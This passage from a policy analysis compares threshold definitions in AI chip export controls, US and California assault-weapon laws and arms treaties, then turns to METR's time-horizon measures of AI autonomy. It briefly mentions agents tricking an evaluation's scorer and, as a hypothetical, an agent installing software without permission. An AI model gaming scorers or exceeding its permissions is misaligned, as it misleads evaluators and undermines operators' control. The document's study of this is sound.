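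Goodman and colleagues recommended repeating both tests at least once a year, and AI probably needs them more often. Where the floor has already passed the ceiling on every trait, no threshold will keep the dangerous ability out of reach. It would then make more sense to assume that adversaries will get the ability and to prepare countermeasures, which is one of the alternatives GAO listed for computers.

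## The two-part test for AI chips and its revisions

In October 2022 the US began restricting sales of AI chips to China. It needed a new definition of the chips covered because Adjusted Peak Performance, the older measure for computers, ignores low-precision arithmetic. The new definition was an AND rule that covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, kept selling to China by slowing its chips' data exchange without changing their calculating speed. The US took a year to respond and has changed the test several times since.

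### How the A100 met both conditions

The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.
- It had a processing score of at least 4,800.

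The score takes account of how long the numbers are as well as how many operations the chip performs:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Many AI chips can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying operations per second by bit length gives about the same score for both. Nvidia's specifications for the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, list 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a score of 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold. The A100's transfer rate was exactly 600 GB/s, and officials had apparently set both thresholds to cover this one chip.

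The transfer rate matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, and slow connections leave these waiting for one another's results, as they did in the clusters of the 1990s. A gaming graphics card may calculate very quickly, but its slow connections make it poorly suited to a supercomputer. The rule excluded such cards by requiring a chip to meet both conditions.

The drafters worded the rule to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so that makers could not avoid it with a software limit that buyers could undo. To calculate a chip's score, exporters had to use the highest speed the maker advertised, with every part of the chip working at once, and the bit length that gave the highest result. Like the missile rules, this measured what a product could do at its maximum, so a maker could still avoid the rule by lowering that maximum.

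### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia learned the structure of the test about six weeks before the rule came out. In late August 2022, the government told the company by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia told investors that the letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing and chip-to-chip transfer.

By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes as essentially an A100 with limited connections. A Chinese distributor's specification listed a transfer rate of 400 GB/s, according to eeNews Europe. In a statement carried by FX Empire, Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". It also said that production had begun in the third quarter, so the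 chip may have existed before the rule was published. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800's score was more than three times the threshold and more than three times the A100's, the chip the US had set out to keep from China. Nvidia could still sell the H800 freely because its transfer rate was below 600 GB/s.

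### What DeepSeek did with H800s

The best evidence of how much the slower connections mattered comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released the language model V3 and reported that it performed comparably to leading closed models. According to the technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours in total, or about 57 days on the full cluster. DeepSeek later stated that it also used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model, R1.

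On the simplest reading, the rule failed. The US wanted to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips, and one of them did so with a chip that Nvidia had designed to be exempt. The US had closed the gap 14 months before V3 came out, but this did not affect chips already in Chinese data centres.

But DeepSeek's report also shows that the transfer limit made training harder. An H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, about 15%, to manage communication between chips. Its engineers wrote special software for this and designed the model so that each piece of text needed data from no more than four of the cluster's machines. They also avoided a common way of dividing a model among chips because it needs faster connections. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips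 and had never been money. The 57 days also cover only the final training run, and a shortage of chips may have mattered more for the earlier experiments.

Both readings are partly right, but the burden was small compared with what the rule was meant to achieve. Some of that 15% would have gone to communication on an H100 too. The special software mostly had to be written only once, and DeepSeek published its methods, so other developers could copy them. Liang's complaint is better evidence for the controls as a whole, including the stricter ones of 2023, than for the transfer condition.

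### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its revision in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials had learned of chips outside the rule with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new definition has no transfer condition, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also reads the revision as removing it, although the bureau told one commenter in the same document that it had kept the condition.

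The revision renamed the processing score "total processing performance". Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", so the bureau now counted multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each step counts as two operations, so the A100's score stayed at 4,992.

Without the transfer condition, the 4,800 threshold alone would have caught the A800 and the H800. But a buyer could have got round it with a larger number of smaller chips, so the bureau added a second measure:

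performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Suppose a maker cut the A100's 826 mm² design into three equal chips. Each would have an area of about 275 mm² and a score of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could get the same total processing power by buying three times as many chips. Dividing a chip into equal parts doesn't change its density, so each would still have the A100's density of about 6.0. The rule would cover all three because it restricts chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92. Cutting the design into four would avoid this restriction, since each quarter would score only 1,248, but the buyer would have many more chips to connect, which adds cost and slows the cluster.

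The definition has two bands, and each band has two alternative routes into it. For data-centre chips going to China, they work like this:

| Band | Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
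| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 25 days' notice, during which the government can object |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 25 days' notice, during which the government can object |

Makers pay for silicon by area, so the lower band makes it expensive to sell a moderately powerful chip outside the rule. A data-centre chip that scored 4,700 could avoid both bands only if its density were below 1.6. That would require more than 2,900 mm² of silicon, over three and a half times the area of an H100.

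Dropping the transfer condition also extended the rule to products that nobody had been worried about. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored above 4,800, and its slow connections no longer exempted it. To soften the rule, the bureau exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800, and let exporters use the notice procedure for those that scored higher. Nvidia released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, within about two months.

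The revision was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but Nvidia told investors that the government applied it to the A800 and H800 on October 23. The earlier date gave Chinese buyers less time to stock up.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20, a cut-down relative of the H100. It had a score of 2,368 and an area of about 814 mm², which gives a density of 2.9. Switching off parts of a large chip lowers its score without reducing its area, so its density falls too. The H20's score was 32 points too low for the first route into the lower band, and its density was 0.3 too low for the second, so Nvidia did not have to give notice.

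Measured by its score, the H20 was a real sacrifice. It had 15% of the H800's processing power, whereas the H800 had kept all of the H100's. But the new definition did not count transfer rate or memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its own memory. Nvidia could make the H20 as good as it liked on both:

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
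| Transfer rate (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a developer runs a finished model. To write each new piece of text, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and for a single user this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read it at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 was meant to be a weak substitute for the H100, but it could be roughly a fifth faster for this job. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it reads the parameters once and does the arithmetic for all of them.

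Officials had chosen their measures with training in mind. Over the next year or so, developers began improving models' results by having them write long chains of reasoning before answering, and by using reinforcement learning, which requires models to generate a lot of text. Both methods depend heavily on memory bandwidth. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were ordering many more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

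The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with part of this in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. These controls covered memory that a supplier shipped separately, for instance to a Chinese chipmaker, but not memory already packaged with a processor, so China could still get it by buying H20s.

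In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also applied to any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. The transfer rate had thus returned as a criterion after 18 months, this time in an OR rule, so reducing only one of the two would not exempt a chip. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. By late May, Reuters reported that Nvidia planned another chip for China with slower, conventional graphics memory.

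The requirement then became much weaker. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed its policy about three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its processing score is nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sales to China the same administration had stopped eight months earlier.

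Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Exporters still need a licence, but the government now reviews applications case by case, without presuming that it will refuse, if the chip is below both of these limits:

- total processing performance of 21,000
- total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s.

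Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and reads its memory at 4,800 GB/s. The rule also names AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900 and reads its memory at 6,000 GB/s. Officials again seem to have set the limits with particular products in mind.

This test reverses the logic of the 2022 test, which a chip could escape by falling below either limit. Under the 2026 rule, a chip gets the easier treatment only if it is below both limits, so a maker gains nothing by cutting memory bandwidth while leaving the score above 21,000. The limits are loose, but they are harder to design around than those of 2022.

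Several other conditions make that even harder. For each product, exporters may send China no more than half the processing power they have shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. If the quota had existed in 2022, Nvidia could not have used this route for the A800. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

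The rule may still have a gap, because its memory limit leaves out memory that a chip reaches over its connections to other devices, as long as the exporter counts that traffic as "interconnect bandwidth". Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it. A maker could try to avoid the memory limit by moving some of a chip's memory to another device and reaching it over such a connection.

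By late 2026 the definition was probably no longer the main limit on sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the bureau approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. China was approving imports case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

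Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries' data centres, which no definition of a chip can prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this practice in its 2023 revision. Its latest response, a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries, dates from November 2026, according to a bureau notice. Exporters now also need licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). On December 3, senators also questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling, but smuggling breaks the rule without revealing a flaw in its definition.

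### How long each gap stayed open

These are the intervals for the three data-centre chips that Nvidia designed to fall outside a published rule. They are approximate because each runs from the date the rule came out to the date the chip became publicly known or available to order.

| Rule | Chip outside it | Months from rule to chip | Next restriction | Months from chip to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
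| October 2022 | A800 (November 2022) | 1 | October 2023 | 11 |
| October 2022 | H800 (March 2023) | 5 | October 2023 | 7 |
| October 2023 | H20 (February 2024) | 4 | April 2025 | 14 |

Nvidia took one to five months to respond to a rule, while the government took 12 months to replace the first rule and 18 months to restrict the H20. Officials had reasons to be slow, since the bureau received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule and consulted its technical advisers on the new formula, which was clearer as a result. But Nvidia could legally sell each chip for most of the time between rules.

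The government moved faster when it acted by letter. Its letters of August 2022 and April 2025 named particular chips and needed no public consultation. But other companies can't read the criteria and may not know whether their own products are covered.

### Exempting AI systems that lack one trait

A rule that covers only AI systems strong in all of autonomy, breadth and skill has the same structure as the 2022 chip rule. A developer that wants to avoid it will weaken the trait its customers would miss least, just enough to fall below the threshold. For chips, that trait was the transfer rate, which Nvidia cut by a third for the A800 and by more than half for the H800.

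Regulators could check for this problem before they adopt a rule. For each trait, they would imagine a system that falls just short on that trait but is as strong as possible on the others, and ask whether it would still be dangerous. If American officials had done this for the transfer rate in 2022, they would have imagined a chip very like the H800. If any of the imagined systems would be dangerous, the rule needs a second way to cover it, like the one suggested earlier for system B, which was extremely broad and skilled but only moderately autonomous. The 2023 revision has one, because it covers any chip with a score of at least 4,800, whatever its density.

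The RTX 4090 shows the danger of overdoing this. If a legislature dropped autonomy as a condition, the strictest limits would apply to every broad and skilled system, even one that only answers questions. The 2026 approach gives a product lighter treatment only if it is below every limit. Like any OR rule, it would also catch narrow systems. Keeping the three-trait rule and adding the second route would be safer.

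The quota in the 2026 rule denies the easier treatment to products that a company makes only for the restricted market. As another safeguard, an AI regulator could likewise refuse to exempt a weakened version of a model if the developer also runs a full-strength version, since the two share most of their abilities, much as the A800 shared the A100's processing power.

Timing is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than it was for chips. Nvidia took only a few months to produce the A800, even though it had to manufacture the chip and permanently disable some of its connections. A developer needs only an afternoon to change what a model is allowed to do, and a customer may be able to reverse the change. People who had already downloaded a model would also keep their copies after a later revision, just as DeepSeek kept its H800s after the 2023 revision. If an agency needs 12 to 18 months to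 amend its definition, it should have the power to add a named system to the rule immediately and publish its reasons afterwards.

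## Counting features in firearms law and arms treaties

From 1994 to 2004, the US banned new rifles as "assault weapons" if they took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five listed features. It allowed rifles that met only part of this test, much as a combination rule would treat AI systems. Gun makers removed a few features and went on selling nearly the same rifles. Some arms treaties that also combine physical features have been harder to evade because those features are expensive to change.

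### The American test of 1994

The ban applied to semiautomatic guns, which fire one bullet for each pull of the trigger and load the next automatically. It named some models, including the AR-15, a civilian version of the US military's M-16. For rifles not on the list, the statute set a test, which the gun-control organisation Giffords reproduces. It covered a semiautomatic rifle that could accept a detachable magazine and had "at least 2 of" these features:

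- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that sticks out beneath the firing mechanism
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel that can take one
- a grenade launcher.

A maker could therefore keep the detachable magazine and any one feature. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) describes how Colt sold a version of the AR-15 that kept the pistol grip but had no flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount. This version worked the same way and accepted the same magazines. Intratec removed the threaded barrel and barrel shroud from its TEC-9 pistol, the assault weapon that criminals used most often, and renamed it the AB-10, for "after ban".

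The law also covered copies of the named guns, but federal officials applied this mainly to exact copies. Legislators had considered banning "substantial substitutes" but dropped the idea to win broader support for the bill.

People on both sides of the gun debate thought the test was superficial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, opponents of the ban called the listed features largely cosmetic. The Violence Policy Center (2004), a gun-control group, complained of "slight, cosmetic differences" and estimated that makers had produced more than a million assault weapons since the ban passed. That figure evidently includes the legal versions, so it reflects how many close substitutes makers sold rather than how many guns broke the law.

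### What the ban did to crime

Congress ordered a study of the ban's effects. Koper and colleagues examined each step by which the ban might work: whether the guns became scarcer and more expensive, whether police then recovered fewer of them, and whether shootings did less harm. They took this approach because crime was falling for many reasons in the 1990s, so simply comparing murder rates before and after 1994 would have shown little.

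Their first evaluation covered 1994 to 1996. Dealers expected the guns to become collectors' items, and advertised prices rose by 50% or more while Congress debated the ban. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice their usual number in 1994. Guns made before the ban took effect stayed legal, so the extra supply brought prices almost back to their earlier level by early 1996.

The second evaluation used police records from six places, some running to 2003. It measured assault weapons as a share of all the guns police recovered, which allows for the general fall in crime:

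| Place | Change in share, banned models | Change in share, banned models and legal substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | −34% | −29% |
| Miami | −32% | −30% |
| St. Louis | −32% | −24% |
| Boston | −72% | −60% |
| Milwaukee (murder cases) | −17% | +2% |
| Anchorage (serious crimes) | −40% | −40% |

The Milwaukee and Anchorage figures are based on about 30 guns or fewer. In the four larger samples, the share of assault weapons fell by at least 24%, even when the legal substitutes were counted as assault weapons. The ban therefore seems to have reduced criminal use of these guns, despite manufacturers' changes to them.

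But most of the decline was in pistols. Among AR-15-type rifles and a few similar models, the share fell by 24% in Baltimore but rose by 10% in St. Louis and 37% in Miami. These figures are uncertain because the records often don't distinguish a banned rifle from its legal version. Makers cut output of AR-15-type rifles by about half after the ban, but they made more in 1999 than in 1994. Output of the altered pistols fell by 80% and kept falling. Koper and colleagues infer that rifle buyers readily accepted the altered versions and pistol buyers did not. A feature test can thus reduce sales if customers value the features, even if the features add little to the danger.

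The ban also limited new magazines to ten rounds, and this limit had more potential to reduce harm. Assault weapons accounted for about 2% of gun crimes before 1994, according to most studies, while guns with larger magazines accounted for 14% to 26%. But about 25 million large magazines already existed and remained legal, and importers brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000. In the four places with data, criminal use of guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s.

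Koper and colleagues could not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence. They thought renewing it might eventually prevent up to 5% of gunshot injuries and deaths, but probably fewer. That estimate depends on the magazine limit, because it comes from a study of one city where attacks with more than ten shots produced nearly 5% of the victims. They had no evidence that removing grips, stocks or bayonet mounts would reduce injuries.

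In 1998 the government banned imports of 58 more rifle models. These had none of the listed military features but could take large magazines made for military rifles. Police requests to trace such rifles fell by 30% between 1998 and 2002, while requests for all guns rose by 19%. The evidence is tentative because police practice also changed, but it suggests that a rule based on what a gun can do was harder to avoid than one based on its accessories.

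Some defenders of the 1994 ban cite mass shootings instead. Newtown Action Alliance's *Senator Diane Feinstein Assault Weapons Ban Guide* includes research finding that public shootings with at least six deaths were less common during the ban. Such attacks are rare, so chance could explain much of the change. The magazine limit was also in force throughout the decade, so the finding cannot show that the feature test helped.

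### California's one-feature test

In 1989, California restricted about 40 gun models by name, and makers responded by selling nearly identical guns under other names. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2016) explains that the state added a general definition in 1999 to stop this. The definition covered semiautomatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least one of several features, such as a pistol grip or a flash suppressor.

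This was stricter than the federal test, but companies still avoided it, both by removing all the features and by making the magazine non-detachable. Guns & Ammo, a publication for gun enthusiasts, describes a "featureless" rifle with a fin on the grip that keeps the thumb from wrapping around it, a telescoping stock pinned in place, and a muzzle brake instead of a flash suppressor. The rifle may be more awkward to hold, but it reloads as quickly as before.

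The other method relied on the state's definition of "detachable", which excluded magazines that required a tool to remove. The regulations counted a bullet as a tool. In 2006 the inventor Darin Prince introduced the "bullet button", a magazine release that a shooter presses with the tip of a bullet. Large manufacturers adopted it, and in the first eleven months of 2014 Californians bought or transferred 50,574 guns with this or a similar device. The attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015 used rifles sold with bullet buttons.

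In 2016 the legislature reversed the magazine condition, so the law now covers rifles without a fixed magazine rather than rifles that can take a detachable one. A fixed magazine is one that cannot be removed without taking apart the firing mechanism. On the day the governor signed the law, Prince announced a device that releases the magazine once the shooter swings the rifle open on its hinge. The Trace (2017) reports that reloading this way takes four motions, versus two with the bullet button. Task & Purpose reports that another company, Springfield Armory, brought out a featureless version of its main rifle for California.

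One company later tried to get around the law by selling a kit that fixed a five-round magazine inside the pistol grip and left the normal opening free for any other magazine. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Gun Parts Manufacturer* (2022) rejected this because the magazine in the grip played no part in loading or firing the rifle. Officials could close this gap without new legislation by interpreting "fixed magazine" according to its function. The one-feature test remains in section 30515 of the California Penal Code.

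Marc Levine, the state assemblyman who sponsored the 2016 law, expected gun makers to find ways around it. "There's always a hardware race," he told The Trace, and he hoped at least to slow the killing. That is a reasonable defence of the law when the workaround makes the weapon less dangerous. Swinging a rifle open to reload takes longer than pressing a button, and a few seconds may let people escape. The defence is much weaker when the workaround is a pinned stock or a missing bayonet mount.

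Delay can also make a gap harder to close. On December 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard challenges to bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. A ruling is due by summer 2027. Cruise (2026, *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case*) reports that the federal government sided with the challengers and argued that the rifles are too popular to count as "unusual". Manufacturers helped make them popular by selling legal versions while the federal ban was in force.

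### Cruisers built to the treaty limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used features that are much harder to change. The US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their total tonnage of "capital ships", the largest warships. A warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons *or* carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. Displacement is the ship's weight, which the treaty measured without fuel.

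Because this was an OR rule, a navy that wanted a ship outside the cap had to stay within both limits. The treaty did not cap the number of such ships, so all five countries built cruisers close to the limits, and about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns became a standard design.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the US, Britain and Japan by capping their cruiser tonnage too. It put cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches in one class and those with guns of 6.1 inches or less in another. Japan had already used up its allowance for the heavier class, so it designed the four ships of the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. They counted as light cruisers, but their designers had planned to replace the turrets with ones for 8-inch guns. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, and by 1940 it had rearmed all four with ten 8-inch guns each.

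Gun calibre was thus a removable feature, although changing it took months in a dockyard rather than minutes at a workbench. Displacement was not removable, because a designer could reduce it only by giving up armour, speed, guns or strength, all of which mattered in battle. Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the finished ships were much heavier. Their builders had also saved weight in the hulls, and the first ships soon needed strengthening.

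Japan could declare the guns truthfully and change them later, but it had to understate the displacement. A condition that is hard to change therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one, because a country that cannot meet it must either break the rule openly or lie. But someone must be able to detect the lie, and the naval treaties had no inspectors.

### Tanks and near-tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, did have inspectors. It allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. A battle tank was a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that met all of these conditions:

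- It weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty.
- It had a gun of at least 75 mm in calibre.
- The gun could turn through a full circle.

Wheeled vehicles that entered service later counted too if they met the other conditions.

Under this AND rule alone, armies could have avoided the tank limit by building 16-tonne tanks. The treaty therefore had another category, "heavy armament combat vehicles", for other armoured vehicles that weighed at least 6 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 mm, unless they were troop carriers. The Soviet PT-76, a light tank with a 76 mm gun, weighed about 14 tonnes, too little to count as a battle tank. A West German tank destroyer had a 90 mm gun and weighed about 27 tonnes, but its gun was mounted in the hull and could not rotate 360 degrees. Both counted as heavy armament combat vehicles, which had a separate limit of 1,500 per alliance.

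The treaty's limits excluded "look-alikes", vehicles that shared a troop carrier's chassis and appearance but could no longer carry a squad of soldiers. Governments still had to report them, and inspectors could look inside.

A separate protocol listed the existing types in each category by name, so nobody had to debate whether the Soviet T-72 was a battle tank, and the general definitions were needed mainly for new models. California's 1989 list failed because it included no general definition and a company could rename a rifle at almost no cost. A list of tanks also goes out of date slowly, because armies replace their tanks over decades.

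The Soviet Union found it easier to move or reassign its weapons than to redesign them. Before it signed the treaty, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. It then transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment was exempt. After the other countries objected, it agreed in 1991 to count that equipment. The technical definitions worked well, but Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023 for political reasons.

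### Removable and built-in traits of AI systems

A condition works well if it contributes to the harm and is expensive to change. These are rough judgments for some of the features above and for their closest counterparts in AI:

| Feature | Contribution to harm | Effort needed to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayonet mount on a rifle | Very small | Trivial |
| Large detachable magazine | Moderate in some attacks | Seconds |
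| Calibre of a cruiser's guns | Large | Months in a dockyard |
| Displacement of a cruiser | Large | A new ship |
| An AI agent's tools and permissions | Large | Minutes |
| An AI model's trained abilities | Large | More training, often expensive |

Autonomy belongs partly in each of the last two rows. An agent's tools, memory and permission to continue without approval come from scaffolding, which a programmer can quickly remove or restore. Its ability to plan a long task and recover from mistakes comes mostly from training. A model trained for long tasks but sold as a chat assistant resembles a Mogami-class cruiser that still has its original guns but could carry heavier ones. A regulator that looked only at the tools would classify the model by the part that is easiest to change.

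A model's breadth and skill are mostly built in. A developer can instruct a general model to discuss only cooking, but its knowledge of chemistry remains, and a user may find a way to reach it. Training compute is like a warship's displacement in that nobody can change it after the model is finished, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as algorithms improve.

Removing an AI model's tools makes it less able to act on its own, whereas removing a rifle's bayonet mount barely affects how dangerous the rifle is. Tool access is therefore worth including as a condition if the tools cannot be restored. A developer can help to ensure this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's parameters.

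Removing a feature may reduce some harm even if the feature is easy to restore, as Levine argued for rifles. Criminals with little technical skill may give up if they have to build their own scaffolding, although a capable group will not. The treaty's category for near-tanks is a better safeguard than that inconvenience, and it is a precedent for the second route suggested earlier for broad, highly skilled systems with only moderate autonomy.

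## Measuring autonomy

A regulator could measure autonomy in three ways that are easy to confuse. A system's unaided ability is the longest task it can finish without help. Its permitted autonomy is what its operator lets it do without asking, and its actual autonomy is what it does without asking, whether or not that is allowed. Suppose a coding agent can do a day's work alone, but its operator lets it edit only one folder and makes it ask before installing anything. The agent has high unaided ability but low permitted autonomy. If it installs a program without asking, its actual autonomy exceeds its permitted autonomy. The Future of Life Institute's definition of autonomy could refer to any of these.

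### Time horizons

The best-developed measure of unaided ability comes from METR, the independent evaluator. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

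1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, experts estimate the length.
2. METR gives a model suitable scaffolding and runs it on each task six times. Software scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer.
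3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to this:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

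Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most likely. Take an invented agent with h = 8 hours and β = 2/3:

| Time a skilled person needs | (t ÷ h)^β | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 1/16 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 1/4 | 80% |
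| 8 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 4 | 20% |

An agent might have a time horizon of 8 hours at 50% success but only 1 hour at 80%. Real agents show similar gaps. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was 12 hours at 50% and a little over 1 hour at 80%.

An employer would care more about the 80% time horizon. A regulator worried about attacks might prefer the 50% horizon, because an attacker can often try again. But repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent, which limits how much retrying helps. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would have raised its success rate to roughly two-thirds. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 94%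 chance of succeeding at least once in four tries.

### The results of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best models reached about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and METR warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

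Measurements of autonomy on long tasks can be unreliable, partly because there are too few long tasks to test with. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its November update added much longer tasks.

METR's note from March gives the size of the main errors for the earlier collection of tasks. The choice of tasks matters most and often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The human times are also rough, since about a fifth of individual attempts are off by more than a factor of three. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because the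 model had done very well on a handful of them.

The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow. This uncertainty matters more for a legal threshold, which depends on the length of the horizon, than for forecasts, which mostly depend on the trend.

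Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software tasks that a program can score. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

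In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-scale estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived them from models' scores on a general index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a regulator should not read a METR horizon of "27 hours" as three days of any office job. METR's figure may be a better guide for hacking, because a break-in, like METR's tasks, has a clear test of success.

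### How the number mixes autonomy with skill

METR says a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people doing the same tasks.

Suppose an agent processes invoices all year without supervision. If a clerk needs three minutes for each invoice and the agent can do nothing harder, its time horizon is about three minutes, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model that solves a mathematics problem in a single answer, without tools, could have a horizon of a full day on similar problems if each would take a person a day. Most people would still call the invoice agent more autonomous.

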